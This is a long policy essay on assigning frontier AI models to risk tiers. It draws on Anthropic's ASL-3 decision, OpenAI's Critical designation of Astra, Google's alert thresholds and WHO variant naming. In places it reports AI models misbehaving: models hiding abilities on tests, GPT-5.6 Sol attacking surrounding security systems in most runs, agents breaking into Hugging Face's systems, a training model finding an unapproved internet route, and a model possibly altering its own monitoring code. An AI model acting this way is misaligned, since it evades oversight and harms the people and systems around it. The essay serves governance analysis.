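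If the test becomes more saturated, no result from it would change the decision. When models that belong in the lower tier pass 85% of the time, even a fail leaves a probability of 6.9%, which is still above the line. Deliberate underperformance has a similar effect. If a quarter of the dangerous models that could have passed the original test hid their ability, a fail would leave a probability of 8.3%. Hidden abilities are a serious problem for a scheme like this because they make a fail, the one result the developer could rely on, less reliable.

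Confirming that a model is dangerous requires a test that harmless models rarely pass. If 5% of harmless models and 90% of dangerous ones passed, a pass would raise the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to 67%. Such tests are usually slow and expensive because they have to resemble the real task.

### When people disagree about the costs

The 19-to-1 ratio is only an illustration, and people with different views of the costs would draw the line elsewhere.

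| Cost of a missed alarm | Line | Pass (14.3%) | Fail (2.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a false alarm | 50% | Don't raise | Don't raise |
| 4 times | 20% | Don't raise | Don't raise |
| 19 times | 5% | Raise | Don't raise |
| 99 times | 1% | Raise | Raise |

The quick test affects the decision only if a missed alarm is between 6 and 36 times as harmful as a false one. Someone who puts the ratio at 99 would raise the tier whatever the result, and someone who puts it at 4 would not raise it on this evidence. These two people could argue about test scores when they actually disagree about how many attackers exist, how much harm they could do, or how harmful a delay would be.

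A false alarm does much less harm when the developer is prepared for it. METR advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because filters take months to develop and early use reveals where they block harmless questions. A developer with working filters can reasonably act on a small probability. One that would have to halt a release while it built them has a much larger *F*, and will be tempted to ask for stronger evidence.

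*M* depends partly on whether the developer can reverse its decision. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards if a later study shows that the tier was too low, so *M* covers perhaps a few months of exposure. For an open-weight model, *M* covers everything anyone will ever do with the weights. METR limits its proposal for twice-yearly trials to decisions a developer can at least partly reverse. If the tier reflects risk as well as capability, the same test results could justify a higher tier for an open-weight model than for a hosted one.

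Much of the cost of a false alarm falls on the developer and some falls on users, but strangers would suffer most of the harm from a missed one. Suppose the true ratio is 19 but the developer expects to bear only a fifth of the harm. It would then calculate a ratio of 3.8 and set the line at about 21%, so it would keep a model in the lower tier at a probability of 14.3%. Developers could at least publish the line they use, so that outsiders could see whether a developer had weak evidence of danger or required strong evidence before raising a model's tier.

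### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

Anthropic faced this decision before it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Its policy required stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the policy also required them if the company had not yet determined that a model was sufficiently far below that threshold, so in effect Anthropic had to show that the lower level was adequate.

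Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the evidence behind applying stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4. The company had judged the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below the threshold for these safeguards. But 3.7 Sonnet had improved on some proxy tasks for weapons work, so Anthropic decided to use the safeguards on its next top model even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. Opus 4 then did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of these tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers reported that it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

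Anthropic also ran a short human trial, which Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, either with basic internet resources alone or with help from Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans. None of the six other developers in the comparison had run such a trial. A two-day trial fits into a release schedule, but it doesn't measure whether people could carry out the plans they draft.

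Anthropic never concluded that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but later explained that it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people who have basic scientific training. It did not apply the higher level to every new model. According to the two models' system card, it released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under the older ASL-2 safeguards.

The decision rule clearly favored raising the tier. The safeguards were ready and added only moderate computing costs, and Anthropic expected them to block legitimate requests in only a narrow range of traffic. Raising the tier unnecessarily would therefore have done little harm, while failing to raise it for a dangerous model could have helped somebody build a weapon. The decision would have been right even if the probability that the model was dangerous was fairly low, though Anthropic did not publish an estimate.

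Anthropic said in May 2025 that it was still evaluating Opus 4 and might return the model to ASL-2. Nine months later, it described the question as ambiguous. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique from 2026, Anthropic now treats several Claude models as able to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and use known chemical or biological weapons. The higher tier began as a precaution and gradually became the normal treatment, though no single test had settled the question.

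### OpenAI's designation of Astra in 2026

OpenAI reached a firm decision on Astra in less than four weeks. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, which was still in development. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of strong test results and on the advice of experts. It had rated earlier models no higher than High. OpenAI immediately tightened its security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

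One of the automated tests was ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it, and has to turn the flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 100%, even when OpenAI set it to use the least reasoning.

OpenAI suspected that some of that score came from memory. The flaws were old enough for Astra to have seen material about them in training, a problem known as contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one from 2024 and used it to break in. This still took skill, but it did not show that Astra could attack software whose flaws nobody had written about.

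The company therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39.0% on it and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 11.5%. Sol had scored 78.5% on the old version. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, because the old score gives credit for partial progress, while OpenAI describes the new results as rates of complete success in running the attacker's code. The new version also separates the two models much better than the old one, on which Astra had no room left to improve. Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

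Tests on real products gave stronger evidence. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, supervising it for safety but giving it no ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's protective sandbox after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of the operating system within 12 hours. Earlier models would rarely pass a test like this, so a success is much stronger evidence than a high score on a saturated benchmark.

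OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, and the company released the model two days later. But OpenAI's definition of Critical requires attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" or entirely new strategies against hardened targets, and the experts' tests covered one browser and one operating system. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34, but neither solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

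The decision rule didn't require OpenAI to prove that the model met the definition of the higher tier, and a strict reader of that definition could reasonably say it hadn't. The browser and operating system attacks made the higher tier quite likely, and a missed alarm could have exposed software that hundreds of millions of people use. "Probably meets" would have been more accurate than "meets".

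The designation came 25 days after the first announcement and before the public had access. The WHO designated Omicron faster, but OpenAI could hold Astra back while it gathered evidence, which made the provisional period much less dangerous.

### Early-warning thresholds and safety buffers

A developer can give itself more time by setting an alert below the capability threshold it is concerned about. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, in force from February 2025, does this for its critical capability levels. It sets an alert threshold for each set of tests, which Google calls early warning evaluations. The distance between the alert threshold and the critical level is the safety buffer. Google aims to make the buffer large enough that, if a model stays below the alert threshold, no model Google develops before the next round of testing will reach the critical level.

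The buffer has to cover both progress and measurement error:

alert threshold = critical level − (fastest likely progress per month × months until the next test) − margin of error

Suppose a score of 80 marks the critical level, models gain at most 4 points a month, the next test is five months away and scores are accurate to within 5 points. The alert level should then be 80 − 20 − 5 = 55. If progress doubled to 8 points a month, the developer would have to lower the alert level to 35 or test every two and a half months. This approach works only if progress is fairly smooth, because a sudden jump could take a model past both the alert and critical levels between tests.

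Gemini 2.5 Pro set off one of these alerts in 2025, for the critical level called Cyber Uplift 1. A model reaches that level if it could help attackers enough to cut the cost of a high-impact cyberattack to a tenth or less. On Google's new set of cybersecurity challenges, the March version solved 6 of 8 easy ones, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. Google considered the hard ones representative of real attacks. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) concludes that the model had passed the alert threshold but not the critical level, and that later versions might reach the critical level within months. Google planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

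When Google repeated some of the tests on the May version, the model solved one fewer easy challenge, two more medium ones and the same number of hard ones. With only 12 hard challenges, one extra success moves the score by about eight percentage points, so the buffer has to include a generous margin of error.

The alert reached the public late. Google had released the model in March, and Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported on 9 April that no model card had appeared. Google published the first version on 16 April, but it said that a report on dangerous capabilities was still to come. An early warning gives the developer time to prepare, but it doesn't help hospitals or software companies if they hear of it after the release. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) welcomed Google's openness but called it "chilling" that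 Google alone had set the threshold and decided whether the model had crossed it.

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company may also update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if it finds that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable in principle, since a false alarm is evidence that the buffer between the alert and the critical level was too wide. But it also makes it easy to dismiss an inconvenient alert, so Google should publish the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change. The framework also lets Google test more often or adjust its alerts if rapid progress makes the buffer too small.

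### What should reopen the decision after release

Developers choose a tier based on the evidence they have at release, so a scheme needs triggers that require them to reassess it. New evidence can change how likely the model is to be dangerous, how much harm would result from missing the danger, or both.

Incidents are the most obvious reason to raise a model's tier, and an incident with one model can be a good reason to retest others. In 2026, AI agents running one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It also used the incident to design a test of whether a model given an extremely hard task will attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, tried to do so in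 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

Waiting for an incident to cause harm would be too slow. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) criticise California's SB 53 because it counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer may discover the theft at once but never learn what the thieves did with the weights. Gomez and colleagues would immediately escalate three kinds of event, even if no one has been harmed: help with weapons of mass destruction, stolen weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model. They take the idea from the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report any case of smallpox.

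The researchers tested their own eight criteria on ten incidents. Five qualified for escalation and two for a lower-level alert. The other three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, qualified for neither. The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack. Small harms spread over many users qualified only when the researchers grouped related incidents. Near misses can also matter if they reveal a fault that other systems share.

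New tools can also make an older model more capable, and METR notes that outside developers may need months to build them. A specialised biology tool that works with an existing model should therefore trigger new tests of that model, particularly if it automates a step where novices tend to fail. Google's framework requires a full reassessment of a later version of a model if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if the improvement could undermine the reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

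Changes in the threat affect *M* more than *p*. In September 2026, Anthropic published a report on eight months of misuse of its models. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber, a biosecurity expert who reviewed the report, describing "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Evidence like this suggests that more people are trying to misuse the models, but it doesn't show that the models are more capable than testers had thought.

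More attempts can justify a higher tier even when every test result stays the same. If the number of attempts doubles, *M* doubles too, and a ratio of 19 becomes 38. The probability needed to raise the tier then falls from 5% to 2.6%. A model that failed the saturated test had a 2.7% chance of belonging in the higher tier, which is now just enough to raise its tier.

### Provisional tiers and permanent caution

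A provisional designation lets a developer act on a small probability of danger without overstating what it knows. At the 14.3% in the example above, the higher tier would be wrong for six models out of seven. Calling all seven confirmed dangers would mislead people and reduce their trust, but leaving them in the lower tier would expose the public to the dangerous one.

The main objection is that, if developers can never rule out danger, every new model will enter the higher tier provisionally and stay there, so the tier will mean little more than "new". Google's alerts partly support this worry. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reports that a later model may have reached the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* shows another reaching the cyber alert but not the critical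 level, just as Gemini 2.5 Pro had. Gomez and colleagues describe the same problem with incidents, where continuous, worldwide harm would keep a trigger always on and make escalation meaningless. They suggest responding instead to abnormal changes in the rate or severity of harm.

Provisional tiers can also confuse readers. In a discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, one reader could not see how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one that it treated as if it had. Anthropic itself admits that it was hurt politically, because it had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but its own uncertainty weakened its case.

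Placing models in a higher tier as a precaution doesn't make the tier meaningless as long as some models stay out of it, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in May 2025. If every frontier model eventually belongs in the higher tier because they can all help novices, the tier is still accurate, but the scheme needs another tier above it to separate out the most dangerous models. The scheme fails when nobody revisits a designation. Astra's provisional period ended with a decision after 25 days. Opus 4's had no deadline, and neither did the interim risk group for SARS-CoV-2, which lasted more than four and a half years.

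Each provisional designation should come with an estimate of the probability, a date for the next decision and the evidence that would settle it. For Astra, that evidence was an unaided attack on a real product. For biological weapons, it might be the next large trial, though that too may be inconclusive. The 2026 critique of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 calls for new tests of whether models can replace or accelerate expert researchers, more evaluations with human participants, and independent assessments. At the time, the newest automated test for that threshold dated from May 2026.

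If the evidence is still unclear when the date arrives, the model should stay in the higher tier, and the developer should have to explain publicly why it couldn't resolve the question. Letting the designation lapse would reward a developer for not running the test.

A low tier, like a provisional high one, should come with a stated level of confidence and a review date, because the evidence for it can be just as weak. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion.

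## What each tier should require

OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels from its safety framework in 2025, explaining that they had played no part in how it carried out the work. If nobody does anything differently when a model moves from Low to Medium, the levels are only labels. Each tier in an alert scheme therefore needs a list of actions and someone to carry out each one.

### Who has to act

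ECDC divides responsibilities well in its response to coronavirus variants. For each class of variant, it publishes one list of actions for itself and another for European countries, so a health ministry can see at once which jobs are its own. The lists also let countries with fewer resources send specimens to laboratories that ECDC funds.

American hospitals get less guidance. In *An Improved Alert System for Emerging Infectious Diseases*, Bhadelia, a doctor at Boston University, argues that US outbreak alerts tend to be binary, either low risk or a crisis. The CDC's tool for assessing new flu strains includes no guidance on how hospitals should prepare, and its health alerts often focus on individual clinicians, so hospitals have to work out the rest themselves and their preparations vary. Bhadelia proposes a tiered alert that would specify the space, supplies, staff and procedures a hospital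 needs at each level. It would also list what scientists don't yet know and what hospitals would have to do depending on the answers.

That last feature would suit provisional designations of AI models. When OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, it listed steps for itself and promised security advice to outside testers. It did not say what a hospital or a water company should do if further tests confirmed the result, although these organizations would have had 25 days to prepare.

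An AI tier needs to specify actions for at least four groups: the developer, governments, other developers, and organisations that have to defend themselves. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* divides the work further, recommending that governments require developers, companies that host models, companies that build products on them, and users to secure the systems they control. The table shows one way a cybersecurity tier could assign actions.

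| Who acts | When the tier is provisional | When the developer confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Tightens isolation and monitoring, and pauses work that doesn't meet the new standard | Releases the model only with tested safeguards, and restricts its most dangerous abilities |
| Governments | Test the model and warn operators of essential services | Help operators with little money or staff to repair their systems |
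| Other developers | Retest their own models of similar strength | Match the safeguards or explain publicly why they haven't |
| Organisations at risk | Check backups and decide who will install urgent repairs | Install repairs faster and watch for new kinds of attack |

The provisional actions should impose little burden, so that evaluators don't hesitate to call for them. They are worth taking early because hospitals and utilities need time to train staff and buy equipment.

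Other developers belong on the list because one company's safeguards affect what its competitors do. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay. OpenAI's framework allows it to reduce its safeguards if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and stay more protective than the other company. Even with these conditions, the least careful developer could gradually lower the standard for everyone.

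### Fixed lists

The simplest way to tie safeguards to a tier is a fixed list, like the one for a BSL-3 laboratory. Everyone knows in advance what the tier requires, and an inspector can compare two companies by checking the same items. A list also gives a developer little room to argue over safeguards when a launch date is close.

Anthropic's early policies listed detailed safeguards. In October 2024 the company began specifying the standard its safeguards had to meet instead. It went further in the 2026 rewrite and stopped listing controls for future levels of capability, because it found such lists "overly rigid". It says AI is changing too fast to specify in advance which safeguards will be needed.

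This objection is fair, because a list from 2023 would probably have concentrated on filters for a chat window, and OpenAI has since set 10,000 agents to work together on a single mathematics problem. But the objection applies mainly to models that don't exist yet. Anthropic still uses the term ASL-3 for its current safeguards, which include filters, exemptions for trusted users, payments to people who find weaknesses, and security controls, and it promises to keep them at least as strong as they are now.

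A developer can also meet every requirement on a list and still be poorly protected. On 20 September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI found a limited route to the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. OpenAI's monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work went on for another two and a half hours. OpenAI would still have complied with a list that required only "monitoring". A better requirement would set a maximum time between detection and shutdown. OpenAI says it can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, a figure an inspector could test.

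### Risk budgets

A risk budget sets a limit on the estimated harm, and the developer chooses how to stay below it. Caputo and colleagues distinguish safeguards that every system in a tier must have from safeguards that move a system into a lower tier. If no combination of measures lowers the risk enough, the developer should not deploy the system.

Take an invented model that would add 90 expected deaths a year through biological attacks, and suppose the limit is 10. A filter stops 80% of the dangerous help, and identity checks stop half of what remains:

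90 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 9

The developer could release the model because the estimated risk would now be under the limit, even though the hazard would be unchanged. The developer could instead have chosen a stronger filter and no identity checks, if that was cheaper or less annoying for users. This freedom is the best argument for risk budgets, because it gives companies a reason to invent better safeguards.

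The weakness is that the second reduction may depend heavily on the first, because people skilled enough to get past the filter may also be good at faking an identity. If the checks stop only a tenth of them, the result is 90 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 16.2, which is over the limit. Nobody has good data on this, and a developer that wants to launch will be tempted to choose the assumption that keeps the model under the limit.

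Budgets also have to cover the whole industry. Ten companies that each added 9 expected deaths would add 90 in total, though each would be under its limit. Caputo and colleagues argue more generally that society accepts the risk from all developers collectively. Someone would have to divide the total among competitors, and a new company would presumably want a share. Risk budgets depend on numerical estimates, so they suit cybersecurity much better than biological weapons.

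### Safety arguments

Anthropic replaces lists of measures with an argument that the developer has to make. For models that could help people with basic training build known chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that every frontier developer make a strong case that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the developer's products or stealing the model's weights. Anthropic names some measures that this will probably require, but the developer may choose others.

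Older industries call such a document a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's Safeguards Reports are a modest version, setting out each way a severe harm could happen, the safeguards against it, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the remaining risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

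A safety argument can account for a new kind of model and for safeguards that only work in combination. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which suits a domain where tests can no longer rule out danger. However, it makes companies much harder to compare, because two may each present a "strong argument" when one has assumed an amateur attacker and the other a well-funded team. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and thinks the best remedy is for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

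Anthropic's own policy does not yet let outside reviewers reject a safety argument, which makes the argument closer to an explanation than a requirement. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a risk report, and outside reviewers publish comments. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only if the report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information, although the company's oversight trust can request one at other times.

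Each existing tier should probably have a short, fixed list of required safeguards, supplemented by a safety argument for each model. The list would set the minimum and keep companies comparable. In the safety argument, the developer would have to show that the minimum is enough for that particular model, assuming the same set of attackers as every other developer. A developer could use the argument to add safeguards but would need outside approval to remove any. American laboratories follow a similar rule for the most dangerous pathogens.

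### What the Critical designation changed for Astra

OpenAI had no list of required safeguards ready for its top tier, Critical, when it needed one. Its 2025 framework says that if a model reaches Critical capability in cybersecurity, the company will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique from that year, pointed out that the response to Critical was still unspecified. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that tier, but on 18 August 2026, eleven days after it announced that Astra might be Critical, it was still planning the revision.

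OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls after the two-week pause in training. OpenAI held back a large training run until 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments in September. It's hard to say how much of the slowdown was due to the tier, because OpenAI was also responding to the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

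Research on Astra had to move into more isolated environments. Safety work went first, and many other projects were still waiting in mid-August. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored, and says the security work caused great expense and delay.

In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, the public version of Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but refusals can't be the only safeguard because attackers can try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried eight times would succeed at least once about half the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but the example shows why OpenAI also looks for suspicious patterns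 across conversations and applies stricter limits to riskier accounts.

OpenAI first gave Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, with access for more defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It warned everyone else that its checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the limits also prevent some agencies and businesses from using Astra to find their own weaknesses. OpenAI did not estimate in its announcement how often any of this would happen. A tier that requires safeguards should also require the developer to measure how much legitimate work they block, because otherwise nobody can tell how much harm false alarms do.

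### Duties that begin before release

A duty should begin when the danger it addresses begins. Thieves can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist, so security against theft has to start during training. The public can misuse a model only after its release, so filters for their requests can wait until then. A model that runs code and uses tools can do damage by itself before or after release.

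OpenAI's framework partly follows this logic. It requires security controls for a High model during development and safeguards against misuse before release. If the model has High capability in cybersecurity, the framework also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. A Critical model needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

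The Hugging Face incident is the best argument for that last rule. According to 日本時事新聞, the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Duties that started at release would never have applied to it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. In research, a model works in isolation and may not have finished its safety training, so the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring. Once employees use the model for their ordinary work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Containment then offers much less protection, so OpenAI has to rely more on the model behaving well. The company requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

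Internal use needs its own requirements partly because a misbehaving model could interfere with the company's safety work. It might alter the code that monitors it or influence how the company trains its successor. Internal tools are also often less restricted than public products. Anthropic recommends that companies limit what any employee, including the chief executive, can do with models that can automate AI research.

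These duties remain necessary even after advance testing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it wrote new tests and added monitoring. Careful internal use carries risk but also produces evidence, which is a good reason to begin with a few employees and restricted permissions.

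Outsiders can't respond to a model they have never heard of. Anthropic has promised to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed publicly. That is a useful minimum, although employees may already be using the model by the time Anthropic makes that determination.

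### Open-weight models

Most of the actions in this section stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists what the developer of a hosted model can still do after release: watch how people use it, limit or cancel their access, update the safeguards, and withdraw the model. None of this works on a downloaded copy. Removing the safeguards is also cheap. The paper cites researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, one of Meta's open-weight models, with less than $200 of computation.

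Raising a model's tier after its weights are published can still warn hospitals and software companies, and hosting services can stop offering the model, but nobody can recall the copies. The work of limiting harm then shifts from the developer to everyone who has to defend against the model, so the decision on whether to publish the weights has to come before the model is released.

Developers should decide whether to publish a model's weights based on what a determined outsider could modify the model to do. Under OpenAI's framework, publishing weights calls for a new assessment, and testers may need to fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular purpose) as part of it. Testing only the finished, well-behaved version would be a mistake, because modified versions may behave very differently. The safety buffer should also be wider, since people will keep building better tools for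 the model for years. A developer could first offer the model through its own servers for some months, then publish the weights only if nothing in that period pointed to a higher tier.

Open-weight models let people keep their data private, adapt a model to a neglected language, repeat each other's research and avoid depending on a few companies. In the lowest tier, these benefits easily outweigh the risk of publishing the weights. In the highest tier, a developer should not publish the weights, because no later action could make up for a mistake. The right requirement for the middle tier is less clear. If an equally capable open model already exists, withholding another achieves little, but the developer should have to show that the existing model is as capable in the dangerous domain.

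### Using the tier to decide who gets access

Under the MAIAM proposal, regulators would use tiers to decide who may use a model. Small models for learning would be open to everyone, including anonymous users, and their weights could be public. More capable models for research and business would require registration, with stricter checks as capability rose. Frontier models would be available only to vetted organisations, which would have to identify themselves and let the provider log their use. A model would be placed in the highest tier indicated by its capability, autonomy, field of use or declared purpose, so a developer could not lower its tier by calling the product educational.

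Restricting access makes sense when the same ability helps both attackers and defenders. The provider can let a bank search its own software for flaws without giving the tool to everyone who might attack the bank, and it can cancel access later. OpenAI already vets users of its strongest cybersecurity tools, through Daybreak, and of a life sciences model called Rosalind. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters.

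But the MAIAM proposal restricts too much. A student who wants help with an essay would lose access to all of Astra because it can attack a browser, even though the student has no use for that ability and poses no extra danger by using the rest of the model. OpenAI handled Astra better by restricting the dangerous ability and releasing the rest. This works only if the safeguards reliably separate the two. Otherwise, restricting the whole model may be the only safe option.

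Vetting will also admit some criminals and reject some honest applicants. Suppose 10,000 people apply to use a restricted cyber tool and 20 of them are criminals. A check that rejects 90% of the criminals and 5% of everyone else would admit 2 criminals and turn away 499 honest applicants. That could be justified if one criminal could shut down a power grid. But the honest people rejected would probably include many volunteers who maintain widely used software, and staff at small hospitals with no security department. They may need the tool most, so governments should help them qualify.

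Restricted access also loses its value over time. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which advanced AI can give defenders an advantage. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, the restrictions on the older model mainly inconvenience honest users. A developer that restricts an ability should therefore get it to defenders quickly and set a date for reviewing the restrictions.

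## How tiers are named and announced

Most people who hear about an alert will hear little more than a name. A scheme needs two kinds of name, one for the thing it classifies and one for the tier. In the WHO's scheme for COVID-19 variants, "Delta" is the name of a variant and "variant of concern" is the tier it was placed in.

### Why the WHO chose Greek letters

In early 2021 scientists used three naming systems for coronavirus lineages, so the variant first detected in South Africa was called B.1.351, 20H/501Y.V2 or GH/501Y.V2. *SARS-CoV-2 Variants of Interest and Concern naming scheme* (Konings, Perkins and colleagues, 2021) points out that one wrong digit or misplaced dot could cause confusion. Journalists and politicians often used place names instead.

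Naming virus variants after places stigmatises countries and the people who live in them. It can also mislead, because a variant may arise in a country that does little sequencing and be detected in one that does a lot. Konings and colleagues, a WHO-led group, feared that place names would discourage countries from looking for and reporting variants. India's government had already asked for references to the "Indian variant" to be removed from social media, according to Campbell and Lamberts (2025), in *Disease, denomination and de-stigmatisation*.

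The group rejected replacements made of a prefix and a number because they would have looked too much like the existing codes. Software that recombined syllables from existing words couldn't produce enough short, pronounceable names that weren't already trademarks or the names of people, places or companies. The group also rejected coded locations because someone might decipher them.

On 31 May 2021, the WHO announced Greek-letter names for ten SARS-CoV-2 variants, four of them variants of concern (VOCs) and six variants of interest (VOIs) (Breslow, 2021). Scientists kept their own codes for research, and the WHO published a table linking each letter to the three corresponding scientific codes.

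The Greek letter the WHO gave a COVID-19 variant did not indicate how dangerous the variant was, so the WHO could change its class without renaming it. An AI model should likewise keep its name when its tier changes.

### The skipped letters

In November 2021, the WHO skipped the next two Greek letters, Nu and Xi, and named the new coronavirus variant Omicron. It said that "Nu" was too easily confused with "new" and that "Xi" was a common surname, according to South China Morning Post's *Lambda, Mu ... Omicron?*. The WHO's guidance on naming diseases is to avoid offending any cultural, national or ethnic group. Xi is also the surname of China's president, and Senator Ted Cruz suggested that the WHO was scared of the Chinese Communist Party.

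The WHO had a convincing reason to skip Nu, which sounds like "new" when spoken. Its reason for skipping Xi, that it is a common surname, is weaker, because the WHO had already used Mu, which is also a surname. VICE checked a Chinese government ranking and found that surnames spelled "Mu" in English were 229th and 230th, while those spelled "Xi" were 169th, 228th and 296th. Konings and colleagues had also said that a letter implied no link to any person, place or company that shared its name, and the WHO had used Delta even though Delta Air Lines shared that name.

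Avoiding the name of a head of state is still sensible, and none of this shows that China asked for it. But PolitiFact, citing the New York Times, notes that the WHO didn't explain the omission at first, which led to speculation. The WHO could have avoided most of the trouble by publishing the list in May with the unsuitable letters already excluded. Whoever names AI tiers or models should settle the list and any exclusions before a particular company or government has an interest in the next name.

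### When one name covers too much

Omicron's descendants became better at spreading and at evading immunity, but the WHO kept them all under the same letter. In January 2023 it declined to give XBB.1.5 a new letter, although its technical lead, Maria Van Kerkhove, had called the variant the most transmissible yet. She explained that the new strains were all "behaving in the same way" apart from spreading more effectively (Prater, 2023, *The Kraken COVID variant isn't different enough from other Omicrons*).

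Eric Topol of Scripps Research thought BA.5, an earlier descendant of Omicron, was distinct enough to be called Pi or Sigma. Ryan Gregory, a Canadian biologist, worried that people would hear "Omicron" and conclude that the virus had stopped evolving, or that an infection months earlier still protected them. The WHO was right about ancestry, but people can't tell from ancestry whether they can catch the disease again.

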